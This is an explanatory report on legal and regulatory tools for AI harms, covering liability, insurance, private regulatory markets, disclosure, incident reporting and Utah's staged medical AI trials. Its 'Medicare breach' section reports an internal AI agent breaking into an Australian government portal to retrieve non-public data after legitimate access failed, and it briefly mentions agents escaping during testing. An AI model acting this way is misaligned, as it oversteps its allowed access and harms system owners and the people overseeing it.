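A firm can't lose more than it has. If the operator in the running example has $2 million in assets, a $10 million judgment costs it no more than a $2 million one. Its expected payments without the safeguard are about $400,000 a month, and the safeguard reduces them by only $200,000. The operator therefore saves money by leaving out the safeguard, even though the safeguard is worth twice its cost. Compulsory insurance could restore some of the incentive to include it.

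Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) deals with the extreme version of this problem, in which an AI system causes a disaster too large for any developer or insurer to cover. Damages after such a disaster would come too late and fall far short. Weil therefore proposes collecting some of the money earlier, by adding punitive damages when a similar failure causes a smaller harm. A simplified version of the calculation is

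$$D = \frac{P_c\,(L_c - A)}{n}$$

Punitive damages in smaller cases would make a developer start paying for the risk of a disaster while it could still reduce that risk. The damages in each case should equal the yearly probability of the disaster, multiplied by the part of the loss that the developer and its insurers could not pay, and divided by the expected number of smaller cases a year. Suppose the chance of a $100 billion disaster is one in 10,000 a year, the developer and its insurers could pay $1 billion, and two smaller cases are expected each year. Each of those cases should then carry about $5 million in punitive damages.

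American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, a requirement Weil would drop. The US Supreme Court has also indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. If the smaller case caused $100,000 of damage, a punitive award of $5 million would be 50 times the compensation. Estimating $P_c$, the chance of a catastrophe, is harder still. If the true chance is one in a million rather than one in 10,000, the right award is about $50,000 rather than $5 million, and nobody has enough data on AI disasters to tell which chance is correct.

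The proposal also depends on smaller cases occurring before a disaster. It suits a developer whose agents repeatedly break into other companies' computers better than one whose model shows no sign of trouble beforehand. For companion chatbots, where a large firm can afford to pay for each loss, ordinary damages already achieve most of what Weil wants.

### Delay

Setzer died in February 2024, and his mother's case ended almost two years later without a verdict. Chatbots change much faster than that. Sarel points out that by the time someone sues, an AI system may already give the correct answer, so the claimant has to reconstruct how it used to behave. A legal duty to keep conversation records and old model versions would help, as long as it didn't become an excuse for keeping everyone's private conversations indefinitely.

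A lawsuit can have effects long before a judgment. After the Raines sued, OpenAI announced controls that let parents limit how teenagers use ChatGPT and receive alerts if a teenager may be in distress, ThePrint reports. It's hard to separate the lawsuit's effects from those of the publicity that came with it. Settlements can also compensate families sooner, but they leave other firms uncertain about what the law requires.

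Different courts may also reach different answers. Including Florida's earlier suit, nine state courts are set to consider many of the same claims against OpenAI, according to Bernard and Hendrix. One argument published in AI Frontiers is that judges without deep technical knowledge could shape AI in ways they didn't intend, and that Congress should set uniform rules. Congress hasn't done so, and if victims had to wait for it to act, they would bear the losses in the meantime. A court can also limit itself to a narrow question, such as whether the operator in that case should have tested long conversations.

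### Over-cautious products

An operator pays damages when its chatbot harms someone, but usually earns nothing extra when the chatbot keeps someone alive. An operator whose chatbot ends every conversation at the first sign of distress may pay less in damages while leaving some users worse off. Sarel adds that firms may overspend on precautions because they fear that a court will wrongly find them careless. They may also raise prices to cover lawsuits, and small firms may leave the market.

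*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, raises the possibility that lawsuits could destroy the AI industry. Lawsuits seem unlikely to destroy the largest companies, since OpenAI still offers ChatGPT despite dozens of suits. They could much more plausibly put small operators out of business, and some of those provide services that the large companies don't.

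Negligence deals with this problem better than strict liability, because a court can consider what users would lose if the chatbot refused to talk to them, and can find an operator careless for abandoning someone during a crisis. Strict liability is easier to justify for a product that offers little benefit beyond entertainment, or where victims have almost no chance of proving what the firm did wrong.

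### Malpractice by engineers

Damages against a company may have little effect on the engineer who decides whether a model is ready. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, Sharma (2025) proposes requiring engineers to hold a licence to build commercial AI products, as doctors must to practise medicine. The profession would write technical and ethical standards, and its tribunals would discipline engineers who did not meet them. An engineer told to release an unsafe model could refuse on the grounds that obeying would risk a malpractice finding and the loss of their licence.

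Sharma's example is the rush to build diagnostic tools during the Covid-19 pandemic. Developers produced hundreds of tools within months, and reviewers found basic errors in their training and testing. A malpractice standard suits such errors, since a competent engineer should know not to test a model on its own training data. The standard also allows for randomness, because a doctor whose patient dies after proper treatment has not committed malpractice, and an engineer whose well-tested chatbot missed a referral would not have either.

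Sharma credits Bryan Choi with the narrower idea of holding software engineers to a professional standard in court. Choi doubts that it suits AI, because the field is young and has no agreed standards. Sharma replies that a field develops such standards by creating a profession. This reply is persuasive for testing and record-keeping, where good practice already exists, but less so for emotional dependence, where a tribunal would have little to compare an engineer's decision with. Also, large teams build these models, and an executive often decides whether to release one. The executive wouldn't need an engineering licence unless the law required one to approve the release.

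## Insurers and licensed private regulators

A small operator can ignore most of the harm its chatbot might cause, because it couldn't pay for that harm. If the law made it buy liability insurance, the insurer would have to pay the victims. The insurer would want to know how often the chatbot fails to refer users in crisis to help, and it could refuse cover until the operator fixed the problem. The government could instead license private regulators and make AI firms buy their services. Under either arrangement, a private body chooses the tests and safeguards, and it can change them without a new statute.

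### How an insurer regulates

In the liability example, the chatbot causes an expected $2 million of harm a month, and a $500,000 safeguard would halve it. An insurer that covered all of this harm would charge at least $2 million a month without the safeguard and $1 million with it. The operator saves money by installing the safeguard, even if it has only $2 million in assets. If it can't afford even the lower premium, it has to shrink or close.

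An insurer has to know whether an operator's safeguards work. If it charges every operator the same premium, an insured operator has even less reason to be careful than an uninsured one. Insurers therefore inspect their customers, require safeguards as a condition of the policy, and leave part of each loss with the customer. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sent engineers to examine the boilers it covered. A chatbot insurer could send test messages to the chatbots it covers and repeat them after every update.

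An insurer's costs depend on claims, which may total far less than the harm if few victims sue. The saving on the premium from adding a safeguard may then be too small to pay for it. Emotional dependence that never leads to a lawsuit doesn't affect the premium.

### Loss data, shared failures and limits

An insurer needs records of past losses to set a premium. Suppose insurers have covered 1,000 operators for a year and paid four claims of $10 million each. The best estimate of an operator's yearly risk is 0.4%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 1%, which puts the right premium between $10,000 and $100,000. Car insurers narrow such ranges with data on millions of accidents, but chatbot insurers have few claims to study, and many of those concern models that operators no longer use.

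An insurer also needs losses that don't all happen at once. Suppose each of its 1,000 customers has a 1% chance a year of causing a $10 million loss. The insurer expects ten claims a year. If the losses are independent, it will get more than 20 claims in fewer than one year in 500, so $200 million will almost always cover a year's claims.

Now suppose all 1,000 customers rent the same model, and each year there is a 1% chance that a faulty update leads to a claim against each of them. The average is still ten claims a year, but 99 years in 100 have none and the remaining year has 1,000, which together cost $10 billion.

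Most real cases lie somewhere in between. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of one customer's yearly loss and $\rho$ is the correlation between any two customers' losses, the standard deviation of the average loss across $n$ customers is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{n}+\rho}$$

Without correlation, this falls towards zero as the insurer signs up more customers. In the example, $\sigma$ is about $1 million, and 1,000 customers reduce it to about $31,000 per customer. With a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 customers reduce it only to about $316,000, and a million customers to about $315,000.

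Operators can reduce the correlation by using different detectors and staying on dated model versions. An insurer could require this, or refuse to let all its customers adopt an update in the same week. It could also spread its business across developers, but there are only a few leading ones.

Finally, insurers limit what they pay. If the insurer in the example caps its total payments at $1 billion a year, it covers only a tenth of the victims' losses from the faulty update and has no financial reason to prevent harm above the cap. Governments sometimes take on the largest losses. After American insurers began to exclude terrorism in 2001, Congress required them to offer terrorism coverage and promised federal money for the worst attacks. A similar promise for AI would keep insurance available, but it would give insurers less reason to look for shared failures.

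### What insurers did in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported in *Insurers retreat from AI cover as risk of multibillion-dollar claims mounts* that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from corporate policies. WR Berkley's proposed exclusion would apply to any claim arising from any use of AI, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits* reports that correlated losses had become one of insurers' main concerns.

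PYMNTS's *Insurers Uneasy About Covering Corporate AI Risks* explains that approval would only give AIG the option to use the exclusions later. These requests don't mean that the insurers had stopped paying AI claims. The insurer Mosaic covered some software with AI features but already declined the risks of large language models, which its head of European cyber insurance called "too much of a black box". In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, began offering optional exclusions for generative AI.

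Other insurers were selling cover for the same risks. In May 2025 the Financial Times reported that insurers at Lloyd's of London and a startup called Armilla were offering a policy that pays out if an AI tool performs worse than it did at the start. For example, it could pay out if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. The policy resembles a performance standard, but the baseline is the chatbot's own record, so a chatbot that had always missed 15% of its crisis referrals wouldn't trigger a payment.

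Insurers may exclude AI from their general policies so that they can price the risk separately in new policies, as many did with cyberattacks. No figures yet show whether AI insurers' inspections make chatbots safer.

### How a regulatory market would work

Insurers have no mandate to decide how much risk the public should bear. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose that the government make that decision and that private regulators work out how to enforce it. They argue that legislatures lack the expertise to write technical requirements for AI, and that industry standards bodies lack the democratic authority to make choices about values. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies the scheme would regulate.

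Applied to companion chatbots, their scheme would go like this:

1. The government sets an outcome, such as no more than one missed crisis referral in 10,000.
2. Private regulators, which may be companies or non-profits, apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve it.
3. Every operator must sign a contract with a licensed regulator and pay its fees.
4. The regulator writes the detailed requirements, tests its clients' chatbots and penalises violations.
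5. The government checks the results among each regulator's clients. It can attach conditions to a regulator's licence, suspend it or revoke it.
6. An operator that finds its regulator slow or expensive can switch to another.

Only the government can take away a regulator's licence. A regulator can't close down an operator, but an operator that loses its good standing with its regulator faces penalties. Operators' fees pay for the testing, but the government still needs money and technical staff to supervise the regulators.

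A private regulator can adapt its tests quickly because the statute specifies only the outcome. Suppose teenagers start using a new phrase for suicide. The regulator could notice missed referrals at one operator, add the phrase to its tests and have every client retested within days. By comparison, the California legislature took about 17 months to pass SB 813, its bill on private verification of AI.

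Private regulators can act less quickly when a harm is new. If the government has set outcomes only for crisis referrals, a regulator has no mandate to test for sycophancy. Hadfield and Clark would let governments set broad principles as well as numerical targets. In their example about biological weapons, an expert group would first judge whether a regulator's tests justify "high confidence" that a model is safe, then add more precise criteria as it learned more. Broad principles cover more harms, but they bring back the uncertainty of a broad legal standard.

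A public agency could also rewrite its tests within days. Hadfield and Clark prefer private regulators because such firms could attract investors and engineers, who would try competing methods. They write that inventing such technology is "just not what the public sector is good at". That is too sweeping, since the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, designs and runs its own demanding tests, though few governments have anything comparable.

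The scheme could also work across borders without governments agreeing on a single standard. Hadfield and Clark imagine seven private regulators of facial recognition. Some check the training data, some test the results statistically, and one uses jury-like panels. Each country licenses the regulators whose methods it trusts, and a company picks one licensed in the countries where it wants to operate.

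### What happened to SB 813

Under the March 2025 version of California's SB 813, the Attorney General would designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. This early version would have rewarded developers for accepting private supervision by giving them a complete defence against claims for injuries caused by their certified products, unless the misconduct was intentional.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) warned that this could block a family's lawsuit even if a certified companion chatbot had encouraged a user to commit suicide. It also pointed out that a firm using a certified product would have a reason not to look for dangers, because knowing about them might make a later injury seem intentional. The bill's sponsor, the non-profit Fathom, considered itself one of the few organisations qualified to be a certifier.

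The immunity would also have undermined insurance. An insurer whose certified customers almost never faced claims would have little reason to inspect them.

Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, agreed to replace the immunity with a presumption that a certified developer had taken due care, which a claimant could rebut with evidence. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes that version. By July 2026 the bill no longer included the presumption and would instead have set up a state commission to write minimum and advanced standards, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026).

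The law that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 does not create a commission. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating independent verification organisations, and procedures for suspending them or ending their designation. These organisations may charge a market rate to the firms they assess, but the payment can't depend on the assessment's result. In a lawsuit over harm caused by AI, an audit that follows a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome.

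SB 813 doesn't require any firm to hire a verification organisation, so a careless firm can decline. A careful firm might hire one to reassure customers or a future jury. California has therefore adopted something like the licence in Hadfield and Clark's scheme, but not the requirement to hire a licensed regulator or the government-set outcomes. Adam's Law does require large chatbot operators to hire an auditor, but the auditor doesn't have to be a verification organisation.

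### Other states and Congress

In April 2026 Virginia's governor signed a law directing a state commission to study verification organisations (Fathom 2026). An earlier text from the Virginia General Assembly would have required these organisations to hold a state licence. In May, Connecticut's legislature approved a pilot in which the state would set safety outcomes and independent experts would check whether products meet them, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. The pilot is closer than Virginia's law to Hadfield and Clark's proposal, except that it is voluntary for firms.

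Illinois's frontier AI law requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, which mostly concerns the developer's own safety framework, not whether its models achieve a result chosen by the state.

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from two members of Congress, would require large frontier developers to retain a verification organisation licensed by the federal government (DLA Piper, 2026). The government could revoke these licences, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. The verification organisation would judge whether the developer complies with the Act and whether its safety framework is adequate, so this draft also lacks the measurable outcomes that Hadfield and Clark want.

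### A race to the laxest regulator

Firms that can choose their regulator may choose the one that asks least of them. This went badly with credit-rating agencies, private companies that judge how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Clark and Hadfield describe how the agencies became regulators almost by accident. Investors originally paid for ratings as information. In the 1930s the US government began using ratings to restrict which bonds banks could buy, and from 1973 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) tied financial firms' capital requirements to ratings from a few approved agencies. Also in the 1970s, the agencies began charging the borrowers they rated.

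A borrower now needed a good rating to sell its bonds to many institutions, and it paid the agency that rated it. Orange County, California, had a top rating a few months before it went bankrupt in 1994. In the 2008 financial crisis, agencies rapidly cut whole classes of mortgage-backed securities from the highest rating to junk.

The government had done little to prevent this. The SEC had shielded approved agencies from lawsuits over inaccurate ratings, and a 2006 law prohibited it from regulating their methods. It also couldn't easily withdraw an agency's approval, because so many financial rules depended on the ratings.

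Clark and Hadfield conclude that a government must fund strong oversight of private regulators, keep a few of them from dominating the market, and be able to carry out a threat to revoke a licence. Clark and Hadfield cite a study by Baghai and Becker, which found that after errors damaged its reputation, the rating agency S&P recovered by giving more optimistic ratings than its competitors. More competitors wouldn't have helped if they had also competed on leniency, so preventing dominance only works alongside strong oversight.

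Hadfield and Clark argue that private regulators would compete on price and efficiency, not on how well they protect the public, because all of them would have to achieve the outcomes the government sets. Hadfield (2026) adds in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that a regulator that failed would lose its whole market. Rivals would also have a reason to report cheating.

How well licensing deters leniency depends on the chance that a lenient regulator loses its licence. If a regulator could earn an extra $3 million a year by being lenient, and its licence is worth $50 million, leniency stops being profitable once the yearly chance of losing the licence exceeds 6%. But if the government revokes the licence in only one in five cases where it finds leniency, because the regulator's clients would have nowhere else to go, the yearly chance of finding leniency must exceed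 30%.

The government would have fewer bodies to watch, perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. But it couldn't look only at each regulator's average. If a regulator has 100 clients of equal size, and one misses 1% of its referrals while the rest miss none, the average is 0.01%. That just meets the limit of one in 10,000, although that client exceeds it a hundredfold. For a rare disaster such as a biological attack, there may be no results to measure, so the government would have to judge the regulator's methods.

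Some of the best evidence on private auditors counts against letting clients choose their own. In the Gujarat pollution experiment, auditors became more honest after researchers assigned them at random and paid them from a central fund. A regulatory market lets the client choose and pay the regulator, which preserves competition but also the conflict of interest. A government could compromise by letting operators choose their regulator and assigning someone else at random to repeat some of the regulator's tests.

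### Evidence from other industries

None of these state laws creates a full regulatory market for AI, so the evidence comes from other fields. The closest example is probably the Medical Device Single Audit Program, which Clark and Hadfield describe. A manufacturer pays one private organisation for an audit that regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States accept. Officials check the auditors, partly by watching them work. The number of participating manufacturers rose from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018, when 14 organisations were carrying out audits.

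That growth shows that companies will use such a system, but not that the system makes devices safer. Some of it came about because Canada had announced that it would require these audits from 2019. The auditors check quality management, so their work doesn't show that private regulators can be held to measurable outcomes.

A 2007 law created a similar structure for lawyers in England and Wales. A public board approves and supervises separate regulators, and lawyers pay fees to the one that licenses them. Several of these regulators grew out of the professions' old governing bodies, which limits how much they compete. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that supervises American securities brokers under the SEC, has no competitors.

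The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when the government neglects supervision. The US aviation regulator let Boeing choose and manage the staff who certified its aircraft, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019. Clark and Hadfield argue that independent regulators would have had less of a conflict of interest, but they would still have needed supervision. A 2015 government inquiry found that one inspector, responsible for nearly 400 people doing the regulator's work at manufacturers, had reviewed only nine of them in a year.

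AI also lacks an established supply of private regulators. Industry groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" in a letter that the Assembly committee quotes. Requiring AI companies to buy regulatory services would attract new regulators, but Hadfield and Clark concede that competition is hard to sustain if only two or three companies develop a particular type of AI. Their main example is the testing of frontier models, which few companies build. Companion chatbots might suit the scheme better, because there could be hundreds of operators, enough to divide among several regulators, and officials can count missed referrals.

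## Disclosure, incident reports and staged trials

Officials can't count missed referrals unless operators record them and pass on the figures. A law can require operators to publish test results or report particular failures to an authority. It can also limit a new product to a small group of users until somebody has checked how it behaves with them.

### Publishing performance

Performance disclosure covers test results, known weaknesses and documents about how the developer built the model. It is different from a notice telling users that they are talking to an AI.

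In theory, disclosure can improve products even if the law sets no minimum standard. Suppose three companion chatbots miss 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% of crisis referrals, and users know those figures but not which chatbot each belongs to. Users have to assume that each chatbot misses 0.37%, the average, so the two better operators gain by publishing their rates. Users can then work out that the third operator has the worst chatbot, and it has to improve or lose them.

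This depends on users noticing when an operator publishes nothing, and on all the operators measuring the same thing. An operator that tests its chatbot only on blunt messages might publish a rate of 0.01%. A competitor with an identical chatbot that also tests oblique messages might publish 0.1%, and would look ten times worse because it tested properly.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures how much 13 developers disclose, using 100 indicators on topics such as the sources of training data, the computing power used and the rules for using the model. Seven companies wrote reports on their own practices, and the researchers gathered the information on the other six themselves.

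The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The researchers had changed many of the indicators, so a company could lose points without becoming more secretive, but some companies did stop publishing some information. In 2024, for instance, AI21 Labs disclosed how much energy it used for training, but it didn't in 2025. The index measures openness, not safety, so a company could earn points by publishing very poor test results.

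The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses. That fits the theory, because a corporate customer can refuse to sign a contract until it has seen the documents, whereas a teenager downloading a companion app won't ask for them. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low score but have little to gain from a high one.

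Developers generally ran many tests on their main models, but outsiders could do little with the results because they often lacked the detail needed to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions.

Even a flawless technical report is no use to most parents. Los Angeles County dealt with a similar problem in 1998 by having restaurants display their hygiene inspection results as a letter grade. Companion chatbots might similarly display their number of missed referrals per 10,000, measured by a test the regulator designs, next to the download button. Researchers and competitors would still need the full report to check the number.

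### What counts as an incident

Most published test results describe a model before its release. Incident reports cover what goes wrong afterwards, and sometimes during development, but only if the event meets the law's definition of an incident.

| Law | What a firm must report | To whom | Deadline after the firm finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, serious harm to property or the environment | The national authority where it happened | 15 days, but 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure |
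| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models, under the code of practice | The same kinds of harm, and serious cybersecurity breaches | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days, with 5 for a cybersecurity breach |
| California's SB 53 | Harm from a catastrophic risk, death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with or theft of the weights, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, but 24 hours to a suitable authority if death or serious injury is imminent |

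Under these definitions, similar deaths can carry different reporting duties. If a user dies after a conversation with one of the most capable models, the EU code may require its developer to report the death within ten days. A small company that runs a companion app on an older model would normally have no such duty. SB 53 would probably cover neither death, because a single death counts only if it results from something like a loss of control or stolen weights.

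A definition based on harm also leaves out most failures. In the liability example, the chatbot misses 200 referrals a month, and one miss in a thousand leads to serious harm. That makes about one reportable incident every five months, along with 999 misses that nobody has to report. The operator may not hear about even the serious one, because a user who has died stops writing, just as a user who has lost interest does.

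Reporting every miss individually would overwhelm the authority, since ten such operators would send it 2,000 reports a month. It would be better for operators to report severe harm quickly and everything else in monthly totals. The totals would have to include the number of conversations that needed a referral, which California doesn't require in its annual reports.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

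Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from documents tabled in parliament. The breach took place on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. On 10 September the company reported it to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, by emailing an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff found the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

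According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI explained its part of the delay by saying it had wanted to finish its investigation before giving a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. The EU code deals with this problem by asking for a short initial report, then updates and a final report.

A 15-day deadline starting on 12 August would have required a report by 27 August, two weeks before the email. It couldn't have shortened the first 54 days, when OpenAI apparently didn't know what its agent had done. A deadline that starts on discovery also gives a firm a reason to look less carefully, so it needs to come with a duty to monitor.

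The breach might not have triggered these laws anyway. It injured nobody, so SB 53 would probably not apply. The EU code's category for cybersecurity breaches could fit better, but only if the breach counts as serious, and lawyers disagree about how far the Act covers agents that escape during testing. Even if both laws had applied, OpenAI would have had to inform officials in Brussels and California, not the Australian agency whose server was vulnerable. An incident law should require the developer to tell the owner of the affected system, through a channel that someone monitors day and night.

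### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah runs its staged trials through a regulatory sandbox, which relaxes a rule for one company for a limited time under supervision. Texas, Arizona and Delaware have also created sandboxes, and a bill in Congress would allow waivers of federal rules for up to ten years, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy.

In October 2026 Nolla Health announced a Utah pilot in which an AI issues first prescriptions for acne. Patients must be at least 18. They fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles, and the AI chooses from a short list of creams and other topical treatments. It must turn away or refer severe cases and anyone who is pregnant. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) sets out the three stages:

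| Stage | Patients | What physicians do |
|---|---|---|
| 1, at least four weeks | The first 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2, at least eight weeks | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Everyone after that | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect |

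To move up a stage, the company needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. If a severe adverse event occurs, it must tell the state within 24 hours and go back to having physicians review every prescription, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

Suppose the first 500 cases all went perfectly. By the $3/n$ approximation, the 95% upper bound on the rate of serious mistakes would be

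$$\frac{3}{500} = 0.6\%$$

This would be good evidence that serious mistakes aren't common. An AI that made a serious mistake in one of every 100 cases would have less than a 1% chance of getting through 500 without any. But an AI that made one in every 1,000 cases would have a 61% chance, since $0.999^{500} \approx 0.61$. If Nolla went on to treat 10,000 people, the clean record would still be compatible with 60 serious mistakes. That may be acceptable for a cream that irritates the skin, but not for a drug that can stop someone's heart.

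The record would be even weaker evidence about harm to patients. In the first stage, physicians can stop a bad prescription before anyone uses it, so they would be partly responsible for the absence of adverse events. If the 500 patients include the first 100, only 400 received a prescription from the AI alone, and the upper bound on the rate of adverse events rises to 0.75%. The bound is also much weaker for small groups. If 25 of the 500 patients had very dark skin, on which acne can look different, 25 cases without a failure would still be consistent with a failure rate of about 11% in that group.

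Utah requires 95% agreement, which allows 25 disagreements in 500 cases. Some of those could be harmless, such as a preference for one cream over another. According to the office's *Regulatory Relief Process*, the state also expects companies to publish the AI's disagreement rate next to a measured rate for pairs of humans, which is sensible because physicians disagree with each other too.

In the third stage, rare mistakes become hard to find unless they cause visible harm. If Nolla issued 1,000 prescriptions a month and one of them was seriously wrong, a 10% sample would catch such an error about once every ten months.

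### Updates in the middle of a trial

If Nolla replaced its model after the 300th patient, the remaining 200 cases would be the only direct evidence about the new version. Even if all of them went well, the upper bound would be 1.5% instead of 0.6%.

Starting the trial again after every change would be the safest response, but it would discourage the company from fixing small faults. A more practical rule would require the company to run the new version on the stored records of earlier patients. If the new version changed 12 out of 300 prescriptions, physicians could examine those 12. The company would then go back one stage for the next 50 or 100 patients, because old records can't show how people will answer questions that the old version never asked. If the company replaces the whole model, the trial should go back to the first stage.

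Utah's terms give the state some control over model updates. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires Nolla to follow the methods and safety protocol in its proposal, and requires all parties to sign any amendment. An update that departs from the proposal therefore needs the state's consent, but whether a new model version counts as a departure depends on how precisely the proposal describes the old one. The office's published list of events that return a pilot to full physician review covers critical system failures, data breaches and severe adverse events, but not model updates.

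### Changing the terms as the evidence comes in

In an earlier Utah pilot, an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Board (2026) called for the pilot's suspension and complained that the state hadn't consulted it. The board argued that each refill needs a fresh clinical decision, because a patient might otherwise stay on an unsuitable drug for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) declined, but pointed out that it received detailed monthly reports and could cancel the pilot if the AI missed its safety benchmarks.

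The office has also tightened the terms. Doctronic could originally move to the second phase after 250 prescriptions in total, which would have provided little evidence about any drug the AI had renewed only once or twice. Now each group of medications needs its own 250 prescriptions. The office also removed two drugs from the list.

Utah has also tried something closer to the running example. In December 2024 it signed an agreement with ElizaChat, which develops a mental wellness app for teenage students. The company had to set up a protocol for referring severe cases to trusted adults. If the app held conversations that only a licensed therapist may have, the company had 30 days to correct the problem, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat*.

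A trial of a companion chatbot would need a different timetable from Nolla's. Clinicians could review the first few hundred crisis conversations within a day, but emotional dependence might take a year to develop, and a 12-week trial would miss it. The operator could also randomly assign volunteers to receive the chatbot straight away or later, and compare the two groups. Without a comparison, nobody could tell whether the chatbot had made users lonelier or merely attracted lonely people.

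### Information and the power to act on it

A company can score 14 on the transparency index without having to change anything. Incident reports don't oblige anyone to fix the problem either, unless another law requires it. Utah's trials have more influence on companies because the state controls the next stage and can end an agreement at any time. In July, the Australian government couldn't respond to the Medicare breach because nobody had told it about the breach. It has since set up a taskforce and ordered a review, and Information Age reports that the breach has strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027.

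Most of the other instruments work badly without such data. In the insurance example, four claims among 1,000 operators meant the right premium could be anywhere from $10,000 to $100,000. If a reporting law let insurers pool the records of 10,000 comparable operators and they found 40 claims, the range would shrink to roughly $29,000 to $54,000. A legislature choosing a tolerated failure rate also needs to know what operators already achieve, as does a court deciding whether an operator was careless.

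A firm that reports its failures, like one that tests for them, can give claimants evidence against it. The United States reduces this problem in aviation by letting pilots report their own near misses to NASA in confidence. The regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days.

An AI regulator could offer the same protection from its own fines without taking anything away from victims. Under Utah's agreements, the state already relaxes its own enforcement, but patients can still sue for malpractice, and the company must carry insurance or show that it can pay claims itself.
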